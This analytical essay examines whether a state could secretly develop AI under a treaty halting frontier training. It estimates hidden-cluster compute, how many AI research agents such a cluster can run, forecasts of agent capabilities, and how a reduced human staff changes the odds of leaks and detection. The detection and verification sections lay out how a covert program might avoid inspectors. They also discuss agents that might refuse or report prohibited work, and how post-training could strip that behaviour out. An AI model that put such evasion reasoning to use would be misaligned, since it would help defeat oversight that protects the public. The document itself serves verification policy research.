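The disagreement is partly about how large a useful experiment has to be. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, added up the compute reported in each of the papers behind 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, which is the best evidence that original research is possible on a small cluster.

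The most famous innovation on his list is the Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Its inventors used eight chips of a 2016 design and about 4×10^19 FLOP for all the experiments in their 2017 paper. One H100 would need about eleven hours to do the same amount of computation at the speed MIRI's draft treaty assumes. Nine of the 36 innovations required almost no training because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, which researchers could check with short tests. Some still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's memory among chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

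Barnett gives several reasons why these numbers are too low. Papers usually leave out failed experiments. They also leave out earlier researchers' work and much of the later testing that showed an idea still worked in a large model. Compute requirements are also growing. Among innovations that used a significant amount, the total rose about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, the median one in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP.

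He adds that researchers with fewer chips would use them more carefully and might look for different kinds of ideas. This applies especially to a covert program, where agents could do much of the extra planning.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the main reason to distrust small experiments. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed recent improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computing it needed. Together, the improvements they tested made the model less than 10 times more efficient. Adding other improvements from the literature brought the total to less than 100 times.

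They then trained models of increasing size and found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older type of network, grows with compute.

| Point of comparison | Transformer's efficiency relative to the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Small models, lower quality target | 7.9 times |
| Small models, higher quality target | 29 times |
| Typical training run of 2017 | About 77 times |
| Typical training run of 2023 | 352 times |

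The value for 2023 combines the Transformer with the rule developers first used to size models. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more data, added a factor of 3.7. Together these two changes account for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain.

A researcher who tested the Transformer only on tiny models would have known that it was better, but not how much it would change the field. An idea could even do worse in small models and better in large ones, and a program with few chips would then discard it.

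This evidence is also limited. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had about 29 million parameters, so the figures for large runs are extrapolations. Their study stops at 2023 and excludes reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which have produced much of the progress since. Someone might still find settings that make the older network scale better.

Still, their results weaken Davidson's argument. He reasons that algorithms kept improving over the past decade while near-frontier experiments became scarcer. But if the largest improvements help more as training runs grow, some of that measured progress came from the larger runs, and the progress would be poor evidence about a program with a fixed stock of chips.

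Dependence on scale is a much smaller problem for a covert program that copies existing methods than for one that invents new ones. AI companies have already shown that Transformers work at large sizes, so a covert program doesn't have to discover this itself. It can also get most of the gain from using them at scale. The typical 2023 training run in this analysis used 1.3×10^22 FLOP, and a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could do 77 times as much computation in twelve days.

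### How 1,000 chips limit the number of agents

Suppose each agent always has one experiment running. Such a cluster can then keep N / (e + c) agents at work, where N is the number of chips in the cluster, e is the number each experiment uses, and c is the number needed to run one agent.

| Chips per experiment | Agents at work, if each needs 1/21 of a chip | Agents at work, if each needs 10 chips |
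|---|---|---|
| 1 | 954 | 91 |
| 8 | 124 | 56 |
| 64 | 16 | 14 |

With one-chip experiments like those in PostTrainBench, the compute needed to run each agent greatly affects how many agents the cluster can support. With eight-chip experiments, a 210-fold increase in that compute only about halves the number of agents. With 64-chip experiments, the increase barely matters, and the cluster supports about fifteen agents at a time. The core staff of ten to twenty experts described earlier could manage that many experiments themselves.

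The table is only a rough guide, since agents can share an experiment or spend days on code and analysis between runs. But it suggests that a small program could benefit from using hundreds of agents to prepare data, clean up code and run small tests. Once the program moved on to large tests, more agents would be little help, and its results would depend on how well somebody chose the few experiments it had enough compute to run.

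### A much larger hidden program

A major power may be able to hide far more than a cluster of 1,000 chips. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly control AI chips and continue AI development under supervision. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, says the group expects inspectors to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, which would leave 1.5 percent untraced.

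The group also estimated how much of the world's AI computing power China, if it began a year before the agreement, could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Its 80 percent confidence range was 0.1 to 1.4 percent. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, not adjusted for the chance that someone detects the project. In the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000, compared with 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

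Chips have been diverted on this scale before. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 in violation of American export controls, with a median of 660,000. The smugglers only had to get chips past export controls, while a covert program would also have to hide them from inspectors during use, so the precedent is better evidence about acquiring chips than about keeping them secret.

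With 500,000 chips, a program could reach the MIRI draft's training ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 34 minutes. If it used a tenth of its chips to run agents, it could support 5,000 of them even at ten chips each, which matches the estimated technical staff of all the top AI companies. At DeepSeek's efficiency, it could run about a million. A program this size would have enough labor hours, but it could still lack people with good judgment.

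Yet the AI Futures Project calculates that such a program would take more than a decade to reach an AI powerful enough to be decisive. Some readers doubted this, because AI companies reach superintelligence in 2031 in the group's own scenario without an agreement, and Plan A takes full effect in early 2030. The group replied that computing power is a key driver of progress, and that the covert project has very little of it compared with an ordinary one. About half of the 200 million chips would be doing AI research and development, 200 times as many as the covert project has.

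If a covert program runs its agents on its own hidden chips, 200 times fewer chips means 200 times less labor as well as 200 times less compute. The production function then gives 200 times less research output whatever the value of s, because substitution helps only when one input is more plentiful than the other.

However, progress may slow by less than a factor of 200. Researchers who work in parallel often duplicate each other's work, so 200 times the research effort produces less than 200 times the progress. Whitfill and Wu represent this by raising research effort to a power λ, which is at most 1. The table shows how long a covert program would need to make the progress that the full 100 million chips would make in one year.

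| Hidden H100-equivalents | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 200 years | 14 years | 5 years |
| 1.5 million | 67 years | 8 years | 3.5 years |

The AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade is therefore reasonable if duplication is moderate, but too long if it is severe. Whitfill and Wu left measuring λ to later work, and the values of λ used here are only illustrative.

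The calculation also overstates the covert program's disadvantage in one respect, because it treats all the world's AI research as a single project even though competing companies repeat much of one another's work. If the best of these companies had a fifth of the research chips, the disadvantage would shrink from a factor of 200 to a factor of 40. At λ = 0.5, the covert program would then need about six years to match one year of that company's progress.

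A covert program could go faster still by copying algorithms from legal research. Plan A lets legal research continue and assumes that new algorithms leak to covert projects while chips do not. This is one reason it relies mainly on more computing power for progress and tightly restricts new algorithms. The covert program would not have to repeat the experiments behind a leaked method, and its agents could apply the method with far fewer chips than they would have needed to discover it.

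## How soon the shortage of experts stops mattering

Research agents improve from month to month, so how much a shortage of experts holds back a cheater depends on when the cheating happens. The shortage stops mattering for a given job at a date with three parts:

date = when the best agents can do the job + delay before the cheater has an equal agent + time to put it to use

The delay is about four to eight months for a program that waits for an open-weight model, and close to zero for a state that steals the best model or controls the laboratory that built it. The third part is the time needed to set up the agents, adapt them to the program's own code and learn when to trust them. Nobody has measured how long this takes a newcomer. Three months is a guess, based on the roughly two months outsiders needed to match DeepSeek's serving system.

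### A worked example

Take a software or machine-learning task that would occupy a skilled person for a working month, or 167 hours. In March 2026 the best measured model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. The number of doublings between the two is

log2(167 / 16) = 3.4

How long that takes depends on the doubling time. METR measured a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. Several later estimates are near four months, and the older long-run estimate is seven months.

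| Doubling time | Time needed | Best agents reach 167 hours | Open-weight agents reach it | Covert program has them working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | January 2027 | May to September 2027 | August to December 2027 |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | End of April 2027 | End of August to end of December 2027 | Late 2027 to early 2028 |
| 7 months | 24 months | March 2028 | July to November 2028 | October 2028 to February 2029 |

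METR has since tested newer models on a revised set that includes much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the main results: GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. OpenAI released Astra about six months after the example's starting point. The three rates in the table give horizons of 66, 45 and 29 hours for that month, so a 40-hour week fits the middle row best. A working month is two more doublings away, or about April 2027 at 3.6 months per doubling. The comparison with the table is loose because METR changed its tasks in between.

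### Why the dates could be wrong

A 50 percent chance of success is too low for work that nobody checks. If β in METR's curve is 1, a model's 80 percent horizon is a quarter of its 50 percent horizon. Reaching the same horizon at 80 percent reliability therefore takes two more doublings, or eight months at the middle rate of one doubling every four months. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos Preview an 80 percent horizon of four hours, which fits this ratio.

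Naam's main complaint is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. A benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, while everyday research includes vague requests, faulty tools and problems with no solution. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for tasks their own staff gave to agents. He uses these rates to calculate 80 percent horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

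The 80 percent horizon would have to double 9.3 times to grow from 16 minutes in October 2026 to 167 hours. At four months per doubling, that takes about three years, so the best agents would reach 167 hours in late 2029 and open-weight agents in 2030.

Some of this gap comes from whose time is measured. METR measures how long generally skilled people take, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might finish the same task up to ten times faster. METR's times may therefore describe the staff of a covert program short of experts better than OpenAI's times do.

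He also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trends predict. Agents improved faster on longer tasks. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), they completed 46 percent of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of its four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 percent. If METR's curve fits these numbers, the 50 percent horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, a doubling time of five months. The 80 percent horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16.

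Two data points per month are very few to fit a curve to, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over. But if the pattern is real, agents' ability to sometimes finish a long task is improving much faster than their reliability on short ones. A covert program would then get more work out of its agents each month but still need people to check nearly all of it.

The starting value is uncertain too. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 percent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than the worked example covers in total. METR also guessed how long many of its longest tasks would take a person.

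Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Models could therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and some of the fast growth METR has measured since 2024 may come from that easier range.

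It is also unclear whether the recent rate will last. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' compute and they can no longer expand it so quickly. The November results show no slowdown yet. Forecasters have recently underestimated progress. In January 2026, Cotra gave 24 hours as her median for the best horizon at the end of the year and 40 hours as her 80th percentile, and Astra had reached about 40 hours by September.

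### Which jobs agents take over first

A program whose agents can finish month-long coding tasks may still lack someone to decide which tasks are worth doing. METR's November tests included some work of this kind. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's own researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

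OpenAI's researchers similarly told the company that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those who work on post-training and safety credited people with all of the ideas, though some pretraining researchers had developed ideas jointly with an agent. Staff still thought they were better than AI at choosing what to try, but one pretraining specialist was not at all sure this would last.

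OpenAI's November figures also show that agents' success rates vary widely between engineering tasks. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of cases when monitoring training runs and 72 percent when answering technical questions, but in only 29 percent when building environments for training and testing models and 25 percent when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

The last of these matters little to a cheater, who can download good serving software. The low score for environments matters more, because reinforcement learning depends on them. The high score for monitoring is encouraging for a program without experienced operators.

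Some evidence suggests that judgment may not be the last expert skill AI matches. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, the ability to pick promising experiments. But P-Zero used tasks with checkable answers, where models do best.

OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team or 30 percent of its compute. If a team at 60 percent strength with agents matches a full team without them, a team like those behind the comparable Chinese models would need 100 to 120 people with agents. That is several times the core of ten to twenty experts suggested earlier. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's staff work at the frontier and a cheater might only copy, but the survey is a reason to treat ten to twenty as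 optimistic for the agents of 2026.

Using agents as heavily as OpenAI does would also strain a small cluster. In October the median researcher there used about $2,400 of agent work a day at public prices, enough to rent 50 chips for a full day at $2 an hour each. At that rate, twenty people could use all 1,000 chips in a hidden cluster, leaving none for training models, although public prices overstate how many chips the work needs.

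### Forecasts of automated research

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will fully automate the coding in AI development, a milestone it calls the automated coder. The milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

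Both had shortened their estimates of how long time horizons take to double, from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the 80 percent horizon he thinks an automated coder needs, from three years of human work to one. If horizons double every four months, going from Mythos Preview's four hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would take three years, until early 2029. Kokotajlo's date is earlier partly because he expects AI to speed up its own development.

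The group now prefers a different measure, how much faster AI makes software engineers work. Kokotajlo put the speedup at 2 times in mid-2026 and guessed that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times. He expected the gain, meaning the speedup minus one, to double every five months. The gain would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, to go from 1 to 19, which again leads to the first half of 2028. The agreement between the two methods is weaker support than it seems, because the same person guessed the inputs to both.

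OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI claims to be making strong progress. Lermen cites Jack Clark's estimate of a 60 percent chance that AI research and development will need no people by the end of 2028, but advises some caution about such statements from companies that sell AI. By its own measurements, OpenAI reached its earlier goal of an AI research intern roughly on schedule.

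A September 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Clark and others gives a similar date. Some tentative extrapolations in the paper suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Because Pachocki and Clark co-wrote it, the paper is not fully independent of the companies' own forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys give much later dates. In its June 2026 results, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with an unusually good forecasting record) in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. Much of the difference comes from the institute's definition, which requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A covert program needs agents that are good at one occupation, so its shortage of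 experts could end decades before AI meets that definition.

### Whether the speedup feeds on itself

The earlier forecasts depend partly on AI accelerating AI research. The best evidence on this, which is also the least open to inspection, comes from METR's eleven-week examination of Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

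Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

Even so, the report changed some minds. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. He notes that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

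Tom Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that he now strongly expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He has moved only moderately toward thinking that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. He argues that a twofold speedup rules out the strictest views about compute bottlenecks, but that a bottleneck could still appear later.

For a covert program, I would put even less weight on the Anthropic result. METR found that training compute grew no faster than before, but it did keep growing, and a program running on hidden chips would have no such growth. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that agents were still well short of what a self-sustaining loop on fixed compute would require. So the evidence for early dates is fairly good for the leading companies, but much weaker for a cheater who has to improve agents alone.

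### An early agreement and a late one

The first two parts of the sum divide the possible dates of an agreement into three periods. If states halt AI development before any agent can do a job, a cheating state still needs human experts to do it. If they halt after the best agents can do the job but before open-weight models catch up, only a state that controls a leading company or steals its models has such agents. If they halt after open-weight models have caught up, every state can have such agents, and states can't take them back by agreement.

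At the middle rate in the worked example, the second period for month-long coding tasks begins in spring 2027 and is over by the end of that year. No agreement is in force or close to it, so an agreement will probably come too late to keep this kind of labor scarce. Naam's figures for real work would put the same period in late 2029 and early 2030, which leaves more time. No trend in research judgment is good enough to extrapolate, but an agreement in the next few years could still arrive before agents have that judgment.

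One *AI 2040: Plan A* author also thinks covert projects are much more worrying if the deal begins when the automated coder arrives or later. In the scenario, the deal begins a year before that milestone, and the author thinks an even earlier start would be better. A one-year margin would mean a deal by mid-2027 using Kokotajlo's median, or by mid-2029 using Lifland's.

The same author expects a deal to become easier to reach as AI has larger effects on the world and governments grow more willing to act. But the agents available to a cheater improve over the same period.

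Companies already sell some fairly capable agents. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI classes GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI can still withdraw the model, and says it has strengthened its protection against distillation. But if open-weight models stay four to eight months behind, anyone will be able to download a comparable model during 2027.

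### Whether a halt would freeze a cheater's agents

A late agreement leaves a cheater with capable agents, but it also halts the development of better ones. Scher notes that companies could keep serving their existing models under such an agreement, but they could not train stronger ones for a cheater to rent, distill or steal. If the agents available at that point can write code but can't choose experiments, the cheater would need a research lead for as long as the halt lasts.

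A covert program's research agents could still improve a little at first after a halt. The halt fixes capability at the level of the best model in existence, which is better than the best model in public use. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* mentions three internal Anthropic models that outperform anything the company has released. A cheater who stole one of these after the halt would gain several months of progress at once. A better harness would also improve the agents.

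After that, the cheater would have to improve its agents itself. Lermen gives a simple way to see how slow this could be, by splitting the growth of effective compute into its two sources. The world's physical compute has been doubling about every 7 months and algorithmic efficiency about every 8, so the doubling time T of the two together is

1/T = 1/7 + 1/8, which gives T = 3.7 months

A program with a fixed number of hidden chips has to rely on better algorithms to increase its effective compute. Even if it could match the whole world's research on algorithms, its effective compute would double only every 8 months.

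A covert program could not match the whole world's research effort. If it manages between 1 and 10 percent of the earlier effort, the range Scher guessed would survive a ban, and progress rises with the square root of effort (λ = 0.5), algorithmic efficiency would double every 25 to 80 months. If each doubling of effective compute yields about one doubling of the time horizon, as recent rates suggest, the 3.4 doublings in the worked example would take 7 to 23 years, compared with about one year for the leading companies.

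These time estimates are illustrative, and leaks of legal research would shorten them. They also assume that research effort is fixed, which is the assumption most likely to be wrong. An agent that could do good research without supervision would add to the effort to improve it, and each improvement would let it contribute more.

How well a halt freezes AI progress therefore depends on what the agents can do when it starts. If they are good engineers with poor judgment, as they were in late 2026, a cheater with few experts would probably be stuck near that level for years. If they can already choose and interpret their own experiments, they can replace the researchers the cheater lacks, and only its shortage of chips slows it down.

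## Whether a smaller staff is harder to detect

Slow progress also makes detection more likely, because a cheater has to keep the program secret for as long as it runs. Research agents make secrecy easier because fewer people need to know about the program. But the cheater still has to hide the program's chips, and running the agents takes additional chips.

### What people give away

If agents did most of the engineering, a program could hire 20 experts instead of 200, and could more easily choose people whose absence foreign governments are unlikely to notice. It would also make fewer offers. If half the people it approaches decline, hiring 200 leaves 200 outsiders who know about the offer, while hiring 20 leaves 20.

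A smaller staff also makes interviews less useful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, suggests that inspectors could interview AI workers and look for inconsistencies. Inspectors can compare 19,900 pairs of accounts from 200 workers, but only 190 pairs from 20 workers. A small group can also agree on a story more easily.

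Inspectors could also check whether a laboratory declares about as many staff as its work normally takes. Once legal laboratories use agents in place of engineers, nobody will be sure what number is normal.

Baker and colleagues accept that automation could weaken every detection method that relies on people. They counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, any of whom could in principle report a violation. Baker and colleagues think leaders, data center workers and people who oversee the AI might remain even if agents did all the engineering.

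### What agents cannot hide

A hidden cluster still needs a building, electricity, cooling and a supply of chips. Satellite and infrared images, financial audits and suppliers' records could help inspectors find it. Trying to hide it can involve more people. Satellites might miss an underwater data center, but as Baker and colleagues point out, few companies have experience building one, and their staff might reveal the project. Putting the cluster underground would probably also take more accomplices than housing it in an ordinary building.

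The physical evidence depends on the size of the program. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 1,000 of them use up to 0.7 megawatts before cooling, which is not unusual for an industrial building. A program with 500,000 would use up to 350 megawatts, about a third of the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Agents can add to this evidence. At the high end of the earlier estimate, a program with 1,000 chips would have to triple its cluster to run 200 agents without giving up experiments. It would have to buy and hide the extra equipment, even though fewer people might talk.

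Agents also can't replace the officials who approve the money, arrange the power supply and order the equipment. Some of these people have to know what the site is for.

### The chance that somebody talks

A simple model gives an idea of how much a smaller staff helps. Let N be the number of people who know about the program, T the number of years it runs, and p the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year. If they act independently,

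chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

The table gives the result for a three-year program. The first value of p is illustrative, and the other two are the highest and lowest that the physicist David Robert Grimes estimated from real scandals.

| People who know | p = 0.5% | p = 0.0245% | p = 0.0004% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99.9% | 31% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 95% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 53% | 4% | 0.06% |
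| 20 | 26% | 1.5% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 14% | 0.7% | 0.01% |

How much a smaller staff improves security depends mostly on p. If p is 0.5 percent, a program of 500 people will almost certainly leak, but a program of ten probably won't. If p is as low as Grimes's lowest estimate, even 500 people will probably keep the secret, so replacing them with agents hardly helps.

N includes everyone who knows about the program, whatever their job. Suppose a program has 200 technical staff and another 100 people who know about it, such as officials, guards and suppliers. If agents reduce the technical staff to 20, N falls from 300 to 120. At a p of 0.5 percent, the chance of a leak falls only from 99 to 84 percent. It would fall much further if the program could also keep most of the other 100 from learning what the site is for.

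A small program may also need more time. Ten people who keep a secret for 14 years run about the same risk of detection as 50 who keep it for three.

### Estimating p from real scandals

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that huge supposed plots, such as a faked moon landing, could not have stayed secret. He estimated p from three real cases:

- the US National Security Agency's PRISM program of internet surveillance, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013
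- the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated after a cure became available
- the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence

For each case, Grimes took the number of people involved and the time until exposure, and assumed the chance of exposure by then was at least one half. The estimated chance of exposure per person per year ranged from 4.09 in a million for PRISM to 245 in a million for the FBI scandal.

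His formula differs slightly from the simple model:

chance of a leak = 1 − e^(−T(1 − (1 − p)^N))

His formula caps expected leaks at one a year, however many people know. For 500 people and a p of 0.5 percent, it gives a 94 percent chance of a leak over three years instead of 99.9 percent. At the low values of p he uses, the two formulas give almost the same result.

The choice of whom to count can change p by a factor of a hundred or more. Grimes deliberately made p low. He counted all 30,000 NSA employees as knowing about PRISM, though he thought the true number was probably far smaller. If only 300 people knew, the same method gives a p of 0.04 percent, a hundred times higher. For the FBI he counted 500 forensic staff, because the problems extended beyond one specialty. If only the 28 hair analysts knew, p is about 0.44 percent, close to the illustrative 0.5 percent in the table.

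In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen argues that p may be too high because Grimes used only secrets that came out, and nobody knows how many others never did. Hagen also objects that three such different cases can't support a general rate. Reports on one of them, the Tuskegee study, had appeared in medical journals for anyone to read.

Other critics criticized the equations. A commenter in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) argued that without the faulty parts, the paper contained only a standard probability curve with unsupportable values. In a *Correction* (2016), Grimes admitted that he had miscalculated the risk for groups whose size changes, but his results for groups of constant size were unaffected.

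In the corrected version, the chance that a secret has come out can only rise, whereas in the original it could fall as the people who knew the secret died. A program that replaces its engineers with agents halfway through therefore can't undo the risk it has already taken, and the former engineers still know about the program. Agents are most useful for secrecy if the program never hires those engineers.

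### When people do not act independently

The simple model assumes that each person decides independently, but people in the same program share a government, a security service and beliefs about whether the work is justified. If a program is equally likely to be perfectly disciplined (p = 0) or careless (p = 1 percent), the average p is still 0.5 percent, but the results change.

| People who know | Leak within three years, independent | Leak within three years, shared discipline |
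|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 50 | 53% | 39% |
| 10 | 14% | 13% |

Shared discipline makes the large program much safer but hardly affects the small one, so the benefit of cutting staff from 500 to 50 falls from 47 percentage points to 11. A state with a very effective security service may not need agents to keep a large program secret.

### Who reports, and why

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) provides some evidence about what affects p. Beri and Baker drew a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers and studied each case in detail. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers were insiders, and about four in five of those were mid-level employees or executives.

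At least a third of the sample were executives, far more than their share of most workforces. Senior people may be more likely to report, perhaps because they know more, but reports by executives are also more likely to become famous. If senior people really are more likely to report, agents would replace many of the people less likely to do so, and the average p among the remaining staff would rise.

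At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. At least a third also had a grudge, and 27 percent had a financial motive, although few could have received an official reward. A covert AI program might trouble its members' consciences more than most secret work does, since their own government would have stated in a signed agreement that such work is dangerous.

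But fear keeps some people from reporting. Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers in the study suffered retaliation, and at least 13 percent received death threats. Before they reported, fear of retaliation had discouraged at least 43 percent, and doubt that anyone would act had discouraged at least 40 percent. The study includes only people who reported anyway, so it can't show how many others stayed silent. About three-quarters of the cases were American, so the results may not apply well to a state that imprisons people for leaking.

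Half of the whistleblowers first complained inside their own organization. In a covert program, an internal complaint would warn the leaders before anyone outside heard about it.

Foreign governments could try to raise p by offering informers money or safety. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information, but a covert program might never pay a penalty, so the governments would have to offer a sum themselves. Baker and colleagues also suggest asylum, and regular private visits by all relevant staff to a building that the inspectors control. If every visit lasted equally long, nobody could identify an informer by the time they spent there. Baker and colleagues doubt that such measures would work against a state determined to divide up knowledge and choose loyal staff.

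If incentives make each person five times as likely to leak, they cancel the effect of a fivefold cut in staff. Ten people with a p of 2.5 percent have the same 53 percent chance of a leak as 50 people with a p of 0.5 percent.

### Fewer people who each know more

A state can vet ten people much more thoroughly than 500 and watch them more closely afterwards. It can choose people with families at home, no foreign contacts and long records of secret work. This should lower p, so the benefit of a small staff may be larger than the table shows.

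But a large program can keep most of its staff ignorant. A data engineer in a program of 200 might never learn how large the final training run is, or that it breaks an agreement, while in a program of ten almost everyone has to know. Beri and Baker found that at least 90 percent of the whistleblowers they studied understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, so people who know only a small part of it may rarely report.

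A small staff also gives foreign spies fewer people to recruit, but each recruit would be worth more. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important, partly because it will flood other channels with disinformation and may make electronic communications less secure. It also says that security services could use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will operate, which would make a small staff harder to approach.

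### Logs, refusals and reports by agents

Agents leave a detailed written record of their work, while engineers keep much of what they know in their heads. An agent's instructions, code and results are stored in files that the program needs for finding errors. A defector who copied those files, or a foreign intelligence service that broke into the network, could prove far more than a single engineer could from memory. The program could delete its logs, but a team with few experts would then find it harder to work out why a run had failed.

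Agents might also refuse prohibited work or report it. Baker and colleagues mention this as a possible rule for future AI engineers. No public test seems to have measured how often research agents refuse to help with a covert training program or try to report it, so there is no basis for assigning them a value of p.

Post-training could probably remove either behavior, but Baker and colleagues point out that the people who did this could report it. They would add only a few people to N. An agent on an isolated network would also have no way to contact an inspector unless a staff member passed on its message.

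### How secret nuclear programs came to light

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews the record of nuclear inspectors, who have the most experience detecting secret programs. International inspectors mostly measured material and watched equipment at sites that states had declared. To find secret sites, they relied heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies, which had spies and satellites, and then investigated the suspect sites.

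The older inspection system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon while under inspection, and governments greatly strengthened the rules afterwards. An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, before it was operating.

According to Baker, the older system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons missed secret facilities in some states, but those states either abandoned their programs or were discovered before they built a weapon. The strongest system has no known major failures. However, that record covers at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and it would not include an undetected program.

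The nuclear record probably makes covert AI programs look easier to detect than they are. Uranium and plutonium are rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. A nuclear test also produces waves and particles that distant sensors can detect, whereas a training run uses electricity and produces heat, as any data center does.

A leak is more convincing when physical evidence can confirm it. A tip about a secret nuclear enrichment plant gives inspectors a place to look, and the plant is hard to move before they arrive. By contrast, Hagen describes confessions to political assassinations that never became accepted fact, because outsiders couldn't tell how much to trust them. A rumor about a covert AI program could also be doubted if nobody can say where the chips are. However, rival governments would have more reason to investigate the rumor than most people who hear a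 confession, and better means of doing so.

Even if inspectors believe a leak, it could come too late, because a cheater needs to stay hidden only until it has the model it wants. Hagen notes that many conspiracies succeed with only temporary secrecy.

### Judgments about the odds of discovery

Few people who have studied covert AI programs estimate the probability of detecting one. Scher and colleagues think their draft agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if states adopted it today, though they warn that advances in AI could make it less effective. The agreement combines whistleblowers with intelligence, supply-chain tracking, power monitoring and inspections, so a smaller staff would weaken only part of it.

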